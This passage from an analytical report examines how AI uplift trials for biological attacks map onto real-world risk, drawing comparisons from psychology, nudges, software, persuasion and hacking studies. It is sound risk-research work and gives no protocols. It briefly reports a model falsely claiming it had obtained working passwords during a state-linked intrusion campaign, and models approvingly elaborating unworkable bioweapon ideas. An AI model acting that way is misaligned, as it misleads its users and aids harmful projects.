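Some remedies make other problems worse. A large bonus for success might make participants try almost as hard as an attacker would, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat by using a chatbot. Most people who took Zhang and colleagues' written tests were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to keep working on a hard question.

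## Steps of an attack that trials leave out

Even with the right participants and a fair comparison group, a trial tests only part of an attack. The last premise needed to infer the real-world threat from a trial's results is that the untested parts would not change the conclusion. This premise is false if AI helps much more or much less with those parts than with the tested ones, or if one of them would stop the attacker with or without AI.

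Analysts usually divide a biological attack into broad stages. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) uses five: having the idea, acquiring what is needed, producing the agent, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. The table uses a similar list, with separate rows for setting up a place to work and avoiding detection.

| Stage | Coverage in published biology trials |
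|---|---|
| Intent | None; researchers assign a goal or leave motive out |
| Planning | Written plans and answers |
| Obtaining materials | In writing only; laboratory participants chose from a stocked inventory |
| Setting up | In writing at most; the laboratory was ready to use |
| Production | Separate laboratory tasks with harmless material |
| Delivery | In writing only |
| Avoiding detection | In writing only, with experts judging the plans |

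The five written questions in OpenAI's 2024 study roughly match Walsh's five stages. A trial can therefore include questions about every stage without testing whether participants can carry out any of them.

The trials cover even production less well than the table suggests. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials for their eight-week trial and kept the tasks separate. In a real project, each stage uses what the previous one produced, so an unnoticed mistake can ruin months of later work. In the trial, everyone who reached the virus task received ready-made DNA for it, however badly their own cloning had gone. Participants could also have their cloned DNA checked within 24 hours, feedback that someone working in secret may not get so quickly. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project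 by themselves.

According to Hindustan Times, no published experiment has tested whether AI helps people make real pathogens, which may behave differently from harmless substitutes, or whether it helps them keep production going long enough to make a weapon.

### RAND's study of attack plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the best-known trial of the planning stage. In the summer of 2023, researchers at RAND played attackers in 12 teams of three. Most teams had a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Each team received one of four fictional scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven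 weeks to write a plan, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans individually, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements and rescored the plans. Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and security scores into a single viability score.

The plans written with AI averaged 3.30 and those written without it 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

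Because there were only 12 plans, the 95% confidence interval implied by the reported figures is wide, from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. The models' safeguards also limited their use, and one model refused so many detailed questions that its users mostly went back to searching the internet. Mouton and colleagues did not test any model without safeguards.

Three extra teams showed how much the results depended on who was on the team. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last out of 15. The other team was skilled in using language models, and its plan came first with a score of 5.24. But only four experts scored that plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat records, the team did well because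 it read the academic literature carefully, and the model contributed little.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of 2023. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to a broader claim made when RAND published the report, that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack. The study tested only whether language models improve attack plans. The models it tested are now more than three years old, so the study is useful today mainly as an example of how to run and score such a trial.

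### Better plans and workable plans

A plan can improve a lot and still fail. If it has five fatal errors and AI corrects four, experts should score it higher, but the remaining error would still stop anyone who followed it exactly.

RAND partly accounted for this by using the geometric mean of the biology and security scores (the square root of their product) as the viability score, which favours balanced plans. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2. But a plan with 9 for security and 1 for biology would also get 3, even though a 1 means that its biology cannot work.

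According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic recently found that biologists with doctorates worked faster and wrote better protocols with its models than with the internet alone. But every protocol contained a critical error that would have made it fail in a real experiment.

Errors in a plan offer little reassurance, because a biologist whose experiment fails can look for the cause and try again. A protocol with one error needs fewer repairs than a protocol with five, so a plan's score may be a reasonable guide to how much work remains, but it is not a probability of success. To turn scores into probabilities, researchers would have to carry out harmless plans in the laboratory and record how often plans with each score work.

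### How small gains multiply

The chain model that Sandberg and Nelson used to compare weak and powerful attackers also applies to untested steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose there are five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The overall chance is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or 3.1%. Now suppose AI raises the chance of success by a fifth, to 60%. If it does so at one step, the overall chance becomes 3.75%. If it does so at all five, the overall chance becomes 7.8%, which is 2.5 times what it was without AI. An attacker who can make eight independent attempts at the whole project has much better prospects:

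| AI raises the chance of success by a fifth | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At no step | 3.1% | 22% |
| At one step | 3.75% | 26% |
| At every step | 7.8% | 48% |

A trial of one step would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%. The eight-week laboratory trial had about 77 per group. A trial of that size would probably miss such a rise, but the same rise at every step of an attack could more than double the attacker's chance of success.

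In the chain model, the overall risk ratio is the product of the risk ratios at each step. If a trial finds a ratio of 2 in the laboratory, the ratio for the whole attack is also 2, provided that AI makes no difference at the untested steps. The gain in percentage points, however, is smaller for the whole attack than for the single step unless success at every other step is certain. In the example, AI adds 10 points at one step but only about 0.6 points to the overall chance of success, because most attackers who get past that step fail at another. It would therefore be wrong to report a 10-point gain in the laboratory as a 10-point gain in an attacker's overall chance.

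Walsh applied the multiplication to the accuracy scores from OpenAI's study, treating each score as a chance of success, so that 6 out of 10 became 60%. He drew a score at random for each of the five questions, multiplied the five together and repeated this 10,000 times. The average product was 0.005 without GPT-4 and 0.017 with it, more than a threefold rise. An increase of about 28% at every step is enough to produce this rise, and OpenAI had described the uplift on single questions as mild at most.

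The threefold figure is more an illustration than an estimate. An answer that covers 60% of the key points does not give anyone a 60% chance of success, and Walsh acknowledges that writing a plan differs from carrying it out. The multiplication also compounds chance differences between the groups along with real ones. But the calculation shows that "mild uplift" on each part of a project is compatible with a large change in the whole.

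### When steps depend on one another

The steps of a real attack are not independent, partly because the same person attempts them all. In the laboratory trial, for example, nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. If success at molecular cloning had been unrelated to success at the other two tasks, about two people in each group would have completed all three, but four did with AI and five did without it. These numbers are small, and some of the overlap arose because people who dropped out failed several tasks at once, but some participants were probably better at laboratory work in general.

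In the extreme case, success at every step depends on the same ability. If half of attackers have it, 50% complete all five steps, compared with 3.1% when the steps are independent. If AI gives the ability to another 10% of all attackers, the overall success rate rises to 60%. The success rate at each step again rises by a fifth, but so does the rate for the whole project, because every step requires the same ability. Gains multiply across steps only to the extent that the steps are separate obstacles.

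When several steps need the same skill, AI help with that skill can also raise the chance of success at each of them. Suppose AI teaches people to keep careful records and change one thing at a time, and this raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% at three of the five steps. The overall chance becomes 5.4%, or 1.7 times the original. A trial of only one of those three steps would measure a ratio of 1.2.

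A step that an attacker cannot pass matters even more, because the whole project then has no chance of success, however much AI helps with the other four. If AI raises the chance at that step from zero to 10% and does nothing else, the overall chance rises from zero to about 0.6%. A trial of only the four easier steps would measure no uplift, even though AI had made success possible.

*Who Should We Fear More* similarly finds that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step is the main limit on attackers. Montague (2023) points out that Sandberg and Nelson allowed that one much harder step might overturn their conclusions about who poses the greatest threat. Knowing which step is hardest would help researchers choose what to test in an uplift trial. But the hardest step probably differs between attackers, and very few attackers have left enough evidence to identify it.

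### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive known outside a state. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Between 1990 and 1993 it released large amounts of material that it hoped would spread botulinum toxin or anthrax, but nobody appears to have fallen ill.

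Much of what is known about the failure comes from interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) used these interviews to reconstruct the programme. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. The cult began mass production without evidence that it had one.

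Mouton and colleagues attribute the cult's failure to a lack of understanding of the bacterium and mention the concern that AI could fill such gaps. Bleek describes the failure as "over determined", meaning that any one of several problems would have been enough to cause it. Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, it would almost certainly have exposed its own members, and its crude methods of release would have harmed few other people. In the chain model, fixing only one of these problems would have changed almost nothing.

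The cult's failure doesn't show that a similar group with AI would fail. One AI assistant might have helped with several of the problems, and any competent adviser would have questioned some of the cult's mistakes. Bleek thinks the failure owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of biological weapons, and that other groups may be less inept. The cult also kept trying after repeated failures, so it would have had time to learn from better advice.

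But a group also has to ask for advice and accept it. Aum Shinrikyo's leader seems to have made some of the cult's decisions on a whim, and several of its weapons projects were closer to science fiction than engineering. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's evaluators found the company's models often elaborated approvingly on unworkable biological ideas that experts suggested. A chatbot that did this might have encouraged such projects and led the cult to waste its money faster.

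The cult got further with chemical weapons. It made the nerve agent sarin and used it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people. Transformer quotes the risk researcher David Manheim as saying that the cult had not worked out where and how to release the sarin, and suggests that today's models might have helped with that. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, explained why the biological programme had been harder: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from CNAS, the think tank that published his study, contrasts this with chemical weapons, for which trained people can follow a recipe.

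The same organisation seems to have faced different limiting steps in its two programmes. Advice about delivery could have made the sarin attack much worse, but it would have been useless to the biological programme, which had nothing harmful to deliver. A finding that AI helps with delivery plans would therefore have mattered far more for the sarin programme.

### Deterrence and detection

Aum Shinrikyo also risked being discovered, a condition that no trial reproduces. Bleek thinks the cult avoided the usual legitimate suppliers of bacteria because it feared that investigators could trace a purchase. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land deal in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, although the police knew nothing about the weapons. In 1993 neighbours complained about a smell from one of the cult's buildings and officers took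 samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

The threat of detection thus set the programme back even when the police weren't looking for it, and the police failed to detect it even when they had the evidence. A trial leaves out both effects. Its participants can order the wrong material, ask for more and fail in front of staff without consequences.

Detection matters most for attackers who need many attempts. In the five-step example, eight attempts gave a 22% chance of success without AI and 48% with AI help at every step. If the police had a 20% chance of catching the attacker after each failed attempt, those chances would fall to about 12% and 27%. AI would still slightly more than double the chance of success, but it would add 15 percentage points instead of 25.

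Saving time may also matter more to an attacker than to a trial participant, because for someone in hiding, each attempt is another chance to be discovered. In the laboratory trial, AI typically saved successful participants one attempt at cell culture.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) includes deterrence and detection in a model of lone attackers trying to start an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would try in a given year, the share who would get past the authorities, and the share of attacks that would spread. It then multiplies the probability of an epidemic by the estimated deaths to get expected harm.

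Righetti then considers a scenario in which a trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and experts rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% range for the 1% estimate is 0.15% to 13%.

A 10-point gain in the laboratory therefore becomes a gain of less than one point in annual risk, although that is still about a sevenfold increase. Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would double the share of capable graduates who try, perhaps because success would look more likely. Righetti also assumes that the share whom the authorities stop would not change. Both assumptions are judgements, and the results could be quite different if AI mainly helped attackers avoid detection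 or mainly helped the police. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

### Protection or unmeasured help

People who find the untested steps reassuring can point out that few attackers complete them. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36, or about one in 5,800, involved a biological weapon. Those attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, but Transformer quotes Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University, as saying that people with the skills to use such a weapon don't necessarily want to. If few people have both the skill and the motive, and those few must also find materials, build a laboratory and avoid the police, getting better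 at one part of the work may make little difference.

AI may help most with steps where nobody has measured its effect. Transformer also quotes Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, as saying that the operational side of such attacks is less well understood than design and production. Much of it is logistics and organisation, which take less manual skill than laboratory work and resemble what people already use chatbots for. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users through the development of biological weapons, and calls for benchmarks that cover the key elements of success. Such benchmarks would show where models give good advice, but not how many people could act on it or would have managed without it.

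The fact that past attacks were rare is also weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because AI may give some of a biologist's skill to people who previously had only the motive to attack.

These views are compatible. The untested steps can keep the probability of an attack very low even as AI makes each of them somewhat easier, so the risk can grow several times over and still be small. A laboratory trial that finds no uplift cannot rule out such an increase. Attacks may also remain unlikely when a trial finds large uplift, because an attacker may be unable to complete a step the trial left out.

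Researchers could safely test some of the missing steps by giving participants a budget and an empty room and asking them to complete a harmless biological project in which each task uses the product of the previous one. This would test whether participants can set up a lab, buy ordinary supplies and recover from earlier mistakes. It would take more money and time than the eight-week trial did, and few participants would finish.

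Trials also can't include building the weapon. Hindustan Times notes that making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Supervised trials with volunteers also can't show whether AI would make someone more willing to attack, or how long that person could keep the plan secret.

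## Laboratory effects compared with effects observed outside

There has been no known AI-assisted biological attack, so researchers cannot compare the results of a biology uplift trial with a real attack. In other fields, researchers have measured similar effects both in experiments and in ordinary life. Coppock and Green (2015) write that laboratory and field studies typically differ in their subjects, context, treatment and outcome measures. An uplift trial differs from an attack in all four respects.

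### Psychology experiments

The broadest comparison comes from psychology. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) gathered 217 comparisons of laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?* (Jarrett, 2012) reports a correlation of 0.71 between the two sets of results, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* (Fradera, 2012) reports that 14% of the effects ran in the opposite direction in the field.

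The correlation does not measure how much effects shrink outside the laboratory. If every field effect were exactly half the size of its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1. Jarrett notes that laboratory and field effects often differed greatly in size.

The match also varied by branch of psychology. In occupational psychology, the correlation was 0.89 and only two of 71 effects changed direction. In social psychology, the correlation was 0.53 and a change of direction was nearly ten times as likely. Fradera suggests this is partly because social psychologists report more small effects, which change direction more easily. Mitchell found that large laboratory effects held up more reliably than medium and small ones. By that standard, the modest gain Hong and colleagues estimated for novices in the laboratory is the kind of effect to trust least in a new setting. Large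 effects can also fail to carry over. The large gain on written biology tests did not reappear when other novices worked in a laboratory.

### Nudges and selective publication

A nudge is a small change in how people are offered a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with trials by two teams that run nudges for American government agencies. According to the paper's 2020 draft, the 26 journal trials raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The 126 government trials raised it by an average of 1.4 points, about a sixth as much.

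The academic and government trials measured the same kind of outcome, but the academics' nudges used more face-to-face contact, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. But in the published version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between the two sets of results. Academics tend to publish the trials that find a significant effect, whereas the government teams kept a record of every trial.

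Selective publication exaggerates effects even if every trial is conducted honestly. Suppose a nudge's true effect is 2 points and each trial has a standard error of 2 points. An estimate must reach about 3.9 points to be statistically significant, and roughly one trial in six will produce one that large. If journals publish only those trials, the average published effect will be about 5 points. With 16 times as many people per trial, the standard error would fall to half a point, nearly every trial would be significant, and the published average would be close to the true 2 points.

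In uplift research, publication bias could instead favor small effects. A developer may prefer to report that its model adds little, and a researcher who finds large uplift has a security reason not to publish it. If the unpublished trials that Paskov and colleagues learned about found more uplift than the published ones, the literature understates the risk, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

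Experts did not fully correct for the bias in nudge research. Their median forecast of the government teams' results was 4 points, nearly three times the actual effect. Forecasters who worked on nudges in practice came much closer, with a median of just under 2.

*Scaling Nudges* (2025), an analysis of 123 trials and two large experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, gives another reason why effects shrink, unrelated to publication. Effects tend to be smaller when researchers count a broader outcome, because some people only substitute one action for another. For example, a pharmacy's reminder may bring in customers who would otherwise have had the same vaccine elsewhere. Similarly, some people who attack with a chatbot's help would have attacked in another way without it, so a count of AI-assisted attacks would overstate the increase in attacks.

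### Software developers in trials

Software allows a closer comparison, because researchers have studied AI both in trials and in everyday work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers worked on a complex task set by the researchers. AI cut the time they needed by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval, and Paradis and colleagues warn that the figure may not apply more broadly. In another experiment, developers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI.

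Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied real work instead. Their 16 developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which each developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

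The effect reversed between set tasks and real ones, but the developers, tools and projects also differed. A basic web server resembles much of the code that models learn from, while someone who has worked on a project for five years may have few questions left for a model to answer. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five.

Their organisation, METR, started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), while 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the people who relied most on AI did not want to take part.

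Between 30% and 50% of METR's participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves eight hours on five of them and nothing on the rest. AI then saves 40% of the time overall. If the developer withholds three of the tasks on which AI helps, the saving in a trial of the remaining seven will be only 23%.

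Researchers set the tasks in biology trials, so participants can't withhold any. But people who depend on chatbots can decline to join a trial that may require them to work without one. As more students rely on AI, volunteers may increasingly be people who benefit least from it, in which case trials would understate uplift.

### Software developers at work

Records of everyday work show large increases in the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, comparing people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and finished releases by 30%. More new apps appeared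 in three of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not increase.

These developers chose when to adopt AI, and people may adopt a new tool when they are busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using two tools that do not rely on AI. Commits rose by 14% after people subscribed to GitHub Pro and by 23% after they first used Docker, which packages software. Busy periods therefore can't explain a rise of 180%, but they might explain much of a rise of 30%.

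*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (code changes accepted into a project). The company reached the target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, so a short trial would have shown only a small part of the eventual gain. The study could not separate the effect of practice from that of newer models. Demirer and colleagues saw a similar rise among users of Anthropic's Claude Code and attribute it mainly to better models.

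*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates a much smaller increase in quarterly output, 3.6%, using a classifier to detect AI-written code in the work of 160,000 developers. This figure is apparently an average that includes people who hardly used AI.

| Study | What it measured | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paradis and colleagues | Time on a set task | 21% less |
| Becker and colleagues | Time on developers' own tasks | 19% more |
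| METR, original developers | Time on developers' own tasks | 18% less |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits per developer | 180% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Releases per developer | 30% more |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer | About double after ten months |

The trials timed work that someone had defined in advance, while the field studies counted output. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise without any gain in productivity, if AI writes longer code or people split the same work into more pieces. The tools also improved a great deal between early 2025 and 2026. A 19% slowdown and a 180% rise in commits can therefore both be correct, and the gap between them does not show how far trials understate real effects. Results agree most closely for autocomplete, where Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 36% more commits matches earlier field experiments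 on the same tool.

The drop from 180% more commits to 30% more releases probably has a counterpart in biology. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop in software to the work that people still do themselves, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. A model that helps someone write ten times as many laboratory plans adds little if that person can carry out only one, though better plans can raise the chance that the one attempt succeeds.

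### Persuasion and real donations

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change volunteers' minds in written conversations about British policy. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. These experiments compare AI with human persuaders, rather than people who have AI with people who don't, so they measure how well AI could replace a campaign's staff.

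What people say just after a conversation may not predict what they do, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something non-political, those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

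AI thus kept its advantage when the outcome was money given rather than opinions changed. The results can't show whether the advantage grew, because one is measured in points of agreement and the other in pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is also easier than signing up for a monthly payment. The canvassers had to type, too, so they couldn't use their voices or facial expressions. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

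Most of the effect faded with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The immediate effect matters to someone who wants to swing a vote tomorrow, but the much smaller later effect is more relevant to next year's election.

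A real campaign also has to get people to join the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that most persuasion research leaves out this step. If a conversation moves opinions by 10 points but only one in 50 people accepts the invitation, the average effect on everyone invited is 0.2 points. In their experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. In their simulation, which included the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But the ordinary methods were far easier to use on a large scale, and they concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat.

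That conclusion rests partly on models that were current in early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later experiment with 12,988 people, in which all the models tested were more persuasive about immigration than a video of a human advocate. Like the earlier experiments, it measured the effect on people who were already taking part, so the models' greater persuasiveness does not show how many voters would choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

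### Hacking competitions and real intrusions

The studies of people using AI in cybersecurity show how they use it but do not measure uplift. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed 41 people at a 24-hour contest in which players look for weaknesses in practice systems. All 41 had an AI assistant, so there was no comparison group. Novices often wrote poor prompts, and some kept asking until they got an answer they liked. AI agents working alone avoided these problems. The best agent would have come second in the contest, at a cost of about $96.

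*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single student with no hacking experience for almost a year and compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried the same challenges. The student, who was one of the two researchers, found that AI made it easier to get started, but one person's experience can't show how much others would gain.

The evidence from outside the laboratory comes from developers' reports of misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. It also noted that the model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

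Scoring well in a hacking contest is different from breaking into a real network. Contest organisers plant a weakness in every challenge, and nobody is watching for intruders. A real network may have no weakness that the attacker can find, and its owner may notice the attempt, though an attacker can also pick the worst-defended of many targets. The share of the work that a model does is a third measure, separate from both. A well-staffed intelligence service might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly or with more people. In that case, AI did most of the work but, apart from lowering costs, gave the attackers little they could not have achieved without it.

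### What misuse reports leave out

Calculating a success rate from misuse reports requires knowing how many people tried. The reports include only the cases that a developer detected and chose to publish. Suppose a developer reports ten cases, and those are all it detected. If it detects half of all misuse, there were 20 cases, but if it detects one case in 100, there were 1,000. Even the developer is unlikely to know which is closer. More reports could mean more misuse or better monitoring. The developer may also never find out about misuse by someone who runs a model with published weights on their own computers.

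The detected cases may also be unusual. Attackers who use a model heavily or describe their aims openly are easier to catch than those who ask a few innocent-looking questions. These reports could therefore make attackers in general seem clumsier, or more dependent on AI, than they are.

Even a complete list of misuse cases would not show uplift, because nobody knows what the attackers would have done without AI. Suppose 30 groups use a model and break into their targets. The records of these attacks could look the same whether all 30 groups needed the model to succeed or only five did.

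Reports of misuse are better at showing what is possible. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that attackers can't get useful help from a model with safeguards. A detailed report can also show which steps attackers hand over to AI, so researchers could build trial tasks around them. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that attackers aren't getting help, especially in biology, where few people try and an attacker's question about growing cells may look just like a student's.

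### Lessons for biology

Evidence from other fields does not show how much to adjust a biology result up or down. When nudges were used at scale, their effect was about a sixth of the published one, but selective publication explains most of that gap, so it would be wrong to reduce the result of a preregistered laboratory trial by the same amount. In programming, AI sped people up on set tasks but slowed experienced developers down on their own work, though that slowdown had probably disappeared a year later.

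People's own accounts of how much AI helps them are probably unreliable outside trials too. The developers studied by Becker and colleagues thought they had worked faster with AI when they had worked more slowly, even though they were experts doing familiar work. A biologist's belief that a chatbot doubled their speed is therefore poor evidence of uplift, and so is an attacker's. Later steps should also limit the benefit of earlier gains outside trials, and may limit it more in biology because laboratory work is harder to speed up than code review.

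Attackers can make far more attempts at breaking into networks than at biological projects, so the same improvement per attempt has different results. An attacker can try a thousand networks in the time it takes a novice to grow one batch of cells. With a 1% chance of success at each network, a thousand attempts produce about ten break-ins, and a model that doubles the chance adds about ten more. Someone who can make only five attempts at a biological project with the same 1% chance has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. Doubling the chance per attempt raises that to about 10%, so the project would probably still fail.

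Fast feedback also makes it easier to learn to use AI. A programmer can run a model's code immediately and see whether it works, which gives them many chances a day to learn when to trust the model. A novice in a laboratory may wait days or weeks to find out that the model's advice was wrong. The developers studied by He and colleagues made gains over several months, but similar gains could take much longer to appear in biology, if they appear at all. An AI agent can also finish a digital task by itself, while most biological work still needs a person to carry out the physical steps.

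Biologists could apply the approach Demirer and colleagues used for software to legitimate laboratories. They could follow beginners in teaching and research laboratories as they start to use AI, and compare the experiments they complete with those of similar beginners who have not started. Comparing the results with those of a randomised trial of the same procedures, run at the same time and with the same models, would show whether trials predict gains in ordinary laboratory work. This would be only a partial check on predictions about misuse, because the participants would have supervisors, legal suppliers and no reason to hide.

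## Trials designed to overstate the risk

No trial can reproduce an attacker's circumstances exactly, but researchers can give participants easier ones. If participants still fail with a ready-made laboratory, an unfiltered model and no police to hide from, then attackers, who usually lack these advantages, should fail too. A trial that relies on this reasoning has an *upper-bound design*, meaning that its participants should succeed at least as often as any attacker would.

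### The argument from easier conditions

The argument has four premises:

1. Every condition that matters to success was at least as favourable for the participants as for any attacker of concern.
2. Making a condition more favourable never lowers the chance of success.
3. The participants failed, or very rarely succeeded.
4. There were enough participants for their failure to be informative.

*Conclusion:* attackers would fail, or very rarely succeed.

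The first premise is the hardest to satisfy, because a single unfavourable condition can outweigh all the favourable ones. Suppose a stocked laboratory triples the participants' chance of success, but a deadline that no attacker faces divides it by four. The participants will then succeed only three quarters as often as attackers, so the trial will understate the risk. Researchers can't tell whether the favourable conditions outweigh the deadline unless they know the size of each effect, and they rarely do.

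The second premise is usually true, but extra help can hinder participants. The talking model in the Los Alamos pilot, for example, distracted the volunteers.

The fourth premise rules out most small trials. If all ten people in a group fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate all ten would fail about one time in 20. If 100 people all fail, the limit is about 3%.

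An upper limit on the success rate with AI also limits uplift in percentage points. If at most 1% of attackers could succeed with a model, the model can't add more than one percentage point to their success rate. But this doesn't limit the risk ratio. A model that raised the success rate from 0.01% to 1% would multiply it by 100.

### The eight-week laboratory trial as an upper bound

Some conditions in the 2025 wet-lab trial helped participants, and others restricted them. The table shows whether each condition is likely to make the results overstate or understate the risk from real attackers.

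| Design feature | Success rate in the trial | Uplift in the trial (risk ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Stocked laboratory | Too high, because attackers have to obtain and set up equipment | Probably too low, because AI might have helped with those steps |
| Safety filters off | Too high for the AI group, if attackers face working filters | Too high, for the same reason |
| Separate, simplified tasks | Too high, because early mistakes did not carry over | Unclear |
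| Novices | Too low for trained attackers | Unclear: novices have more to learn, but miss more of a model's mistakes |
| Eight weeks | Too low for attackers who can take longer | Unclear: extra time helps people with and without AI |
| No human help | Too low for attackers with colleagues or teachers | Probably too high, because a chatbot replaces some of that help |
| Models from mid-2025 | Too low for the AI group, compared with today's attackers | Probably too low, if newer models give better advice |

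Four of the seven features make the trial's success rate an underestimate for some attackers, so it is not an upper limit for a trained team that has a year and a current model. It is much closer to an upper limit for a lone novice in the summer of 2025 who had only eight weeks and nobody to ask, because the remaining conditions were all favorable to that person. Hong and colleagues had simplified the molecular cloning task in particular.

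Even so, only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks. In a companion survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted 27% for this group and 12% for the comparison group. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that few such novices would have succeeded on their own, though it is weak evidence about how much AI helped them.

### Higher success, lower uplift

The stocked laboratory probably made the success rate too high and the uplift too low. For example, suppose that 10% of attackers can set up a laboratory without AI and 30% can with it. Of those who have a laboratory, 20% can do the work without AI and 25% can with it.

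| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
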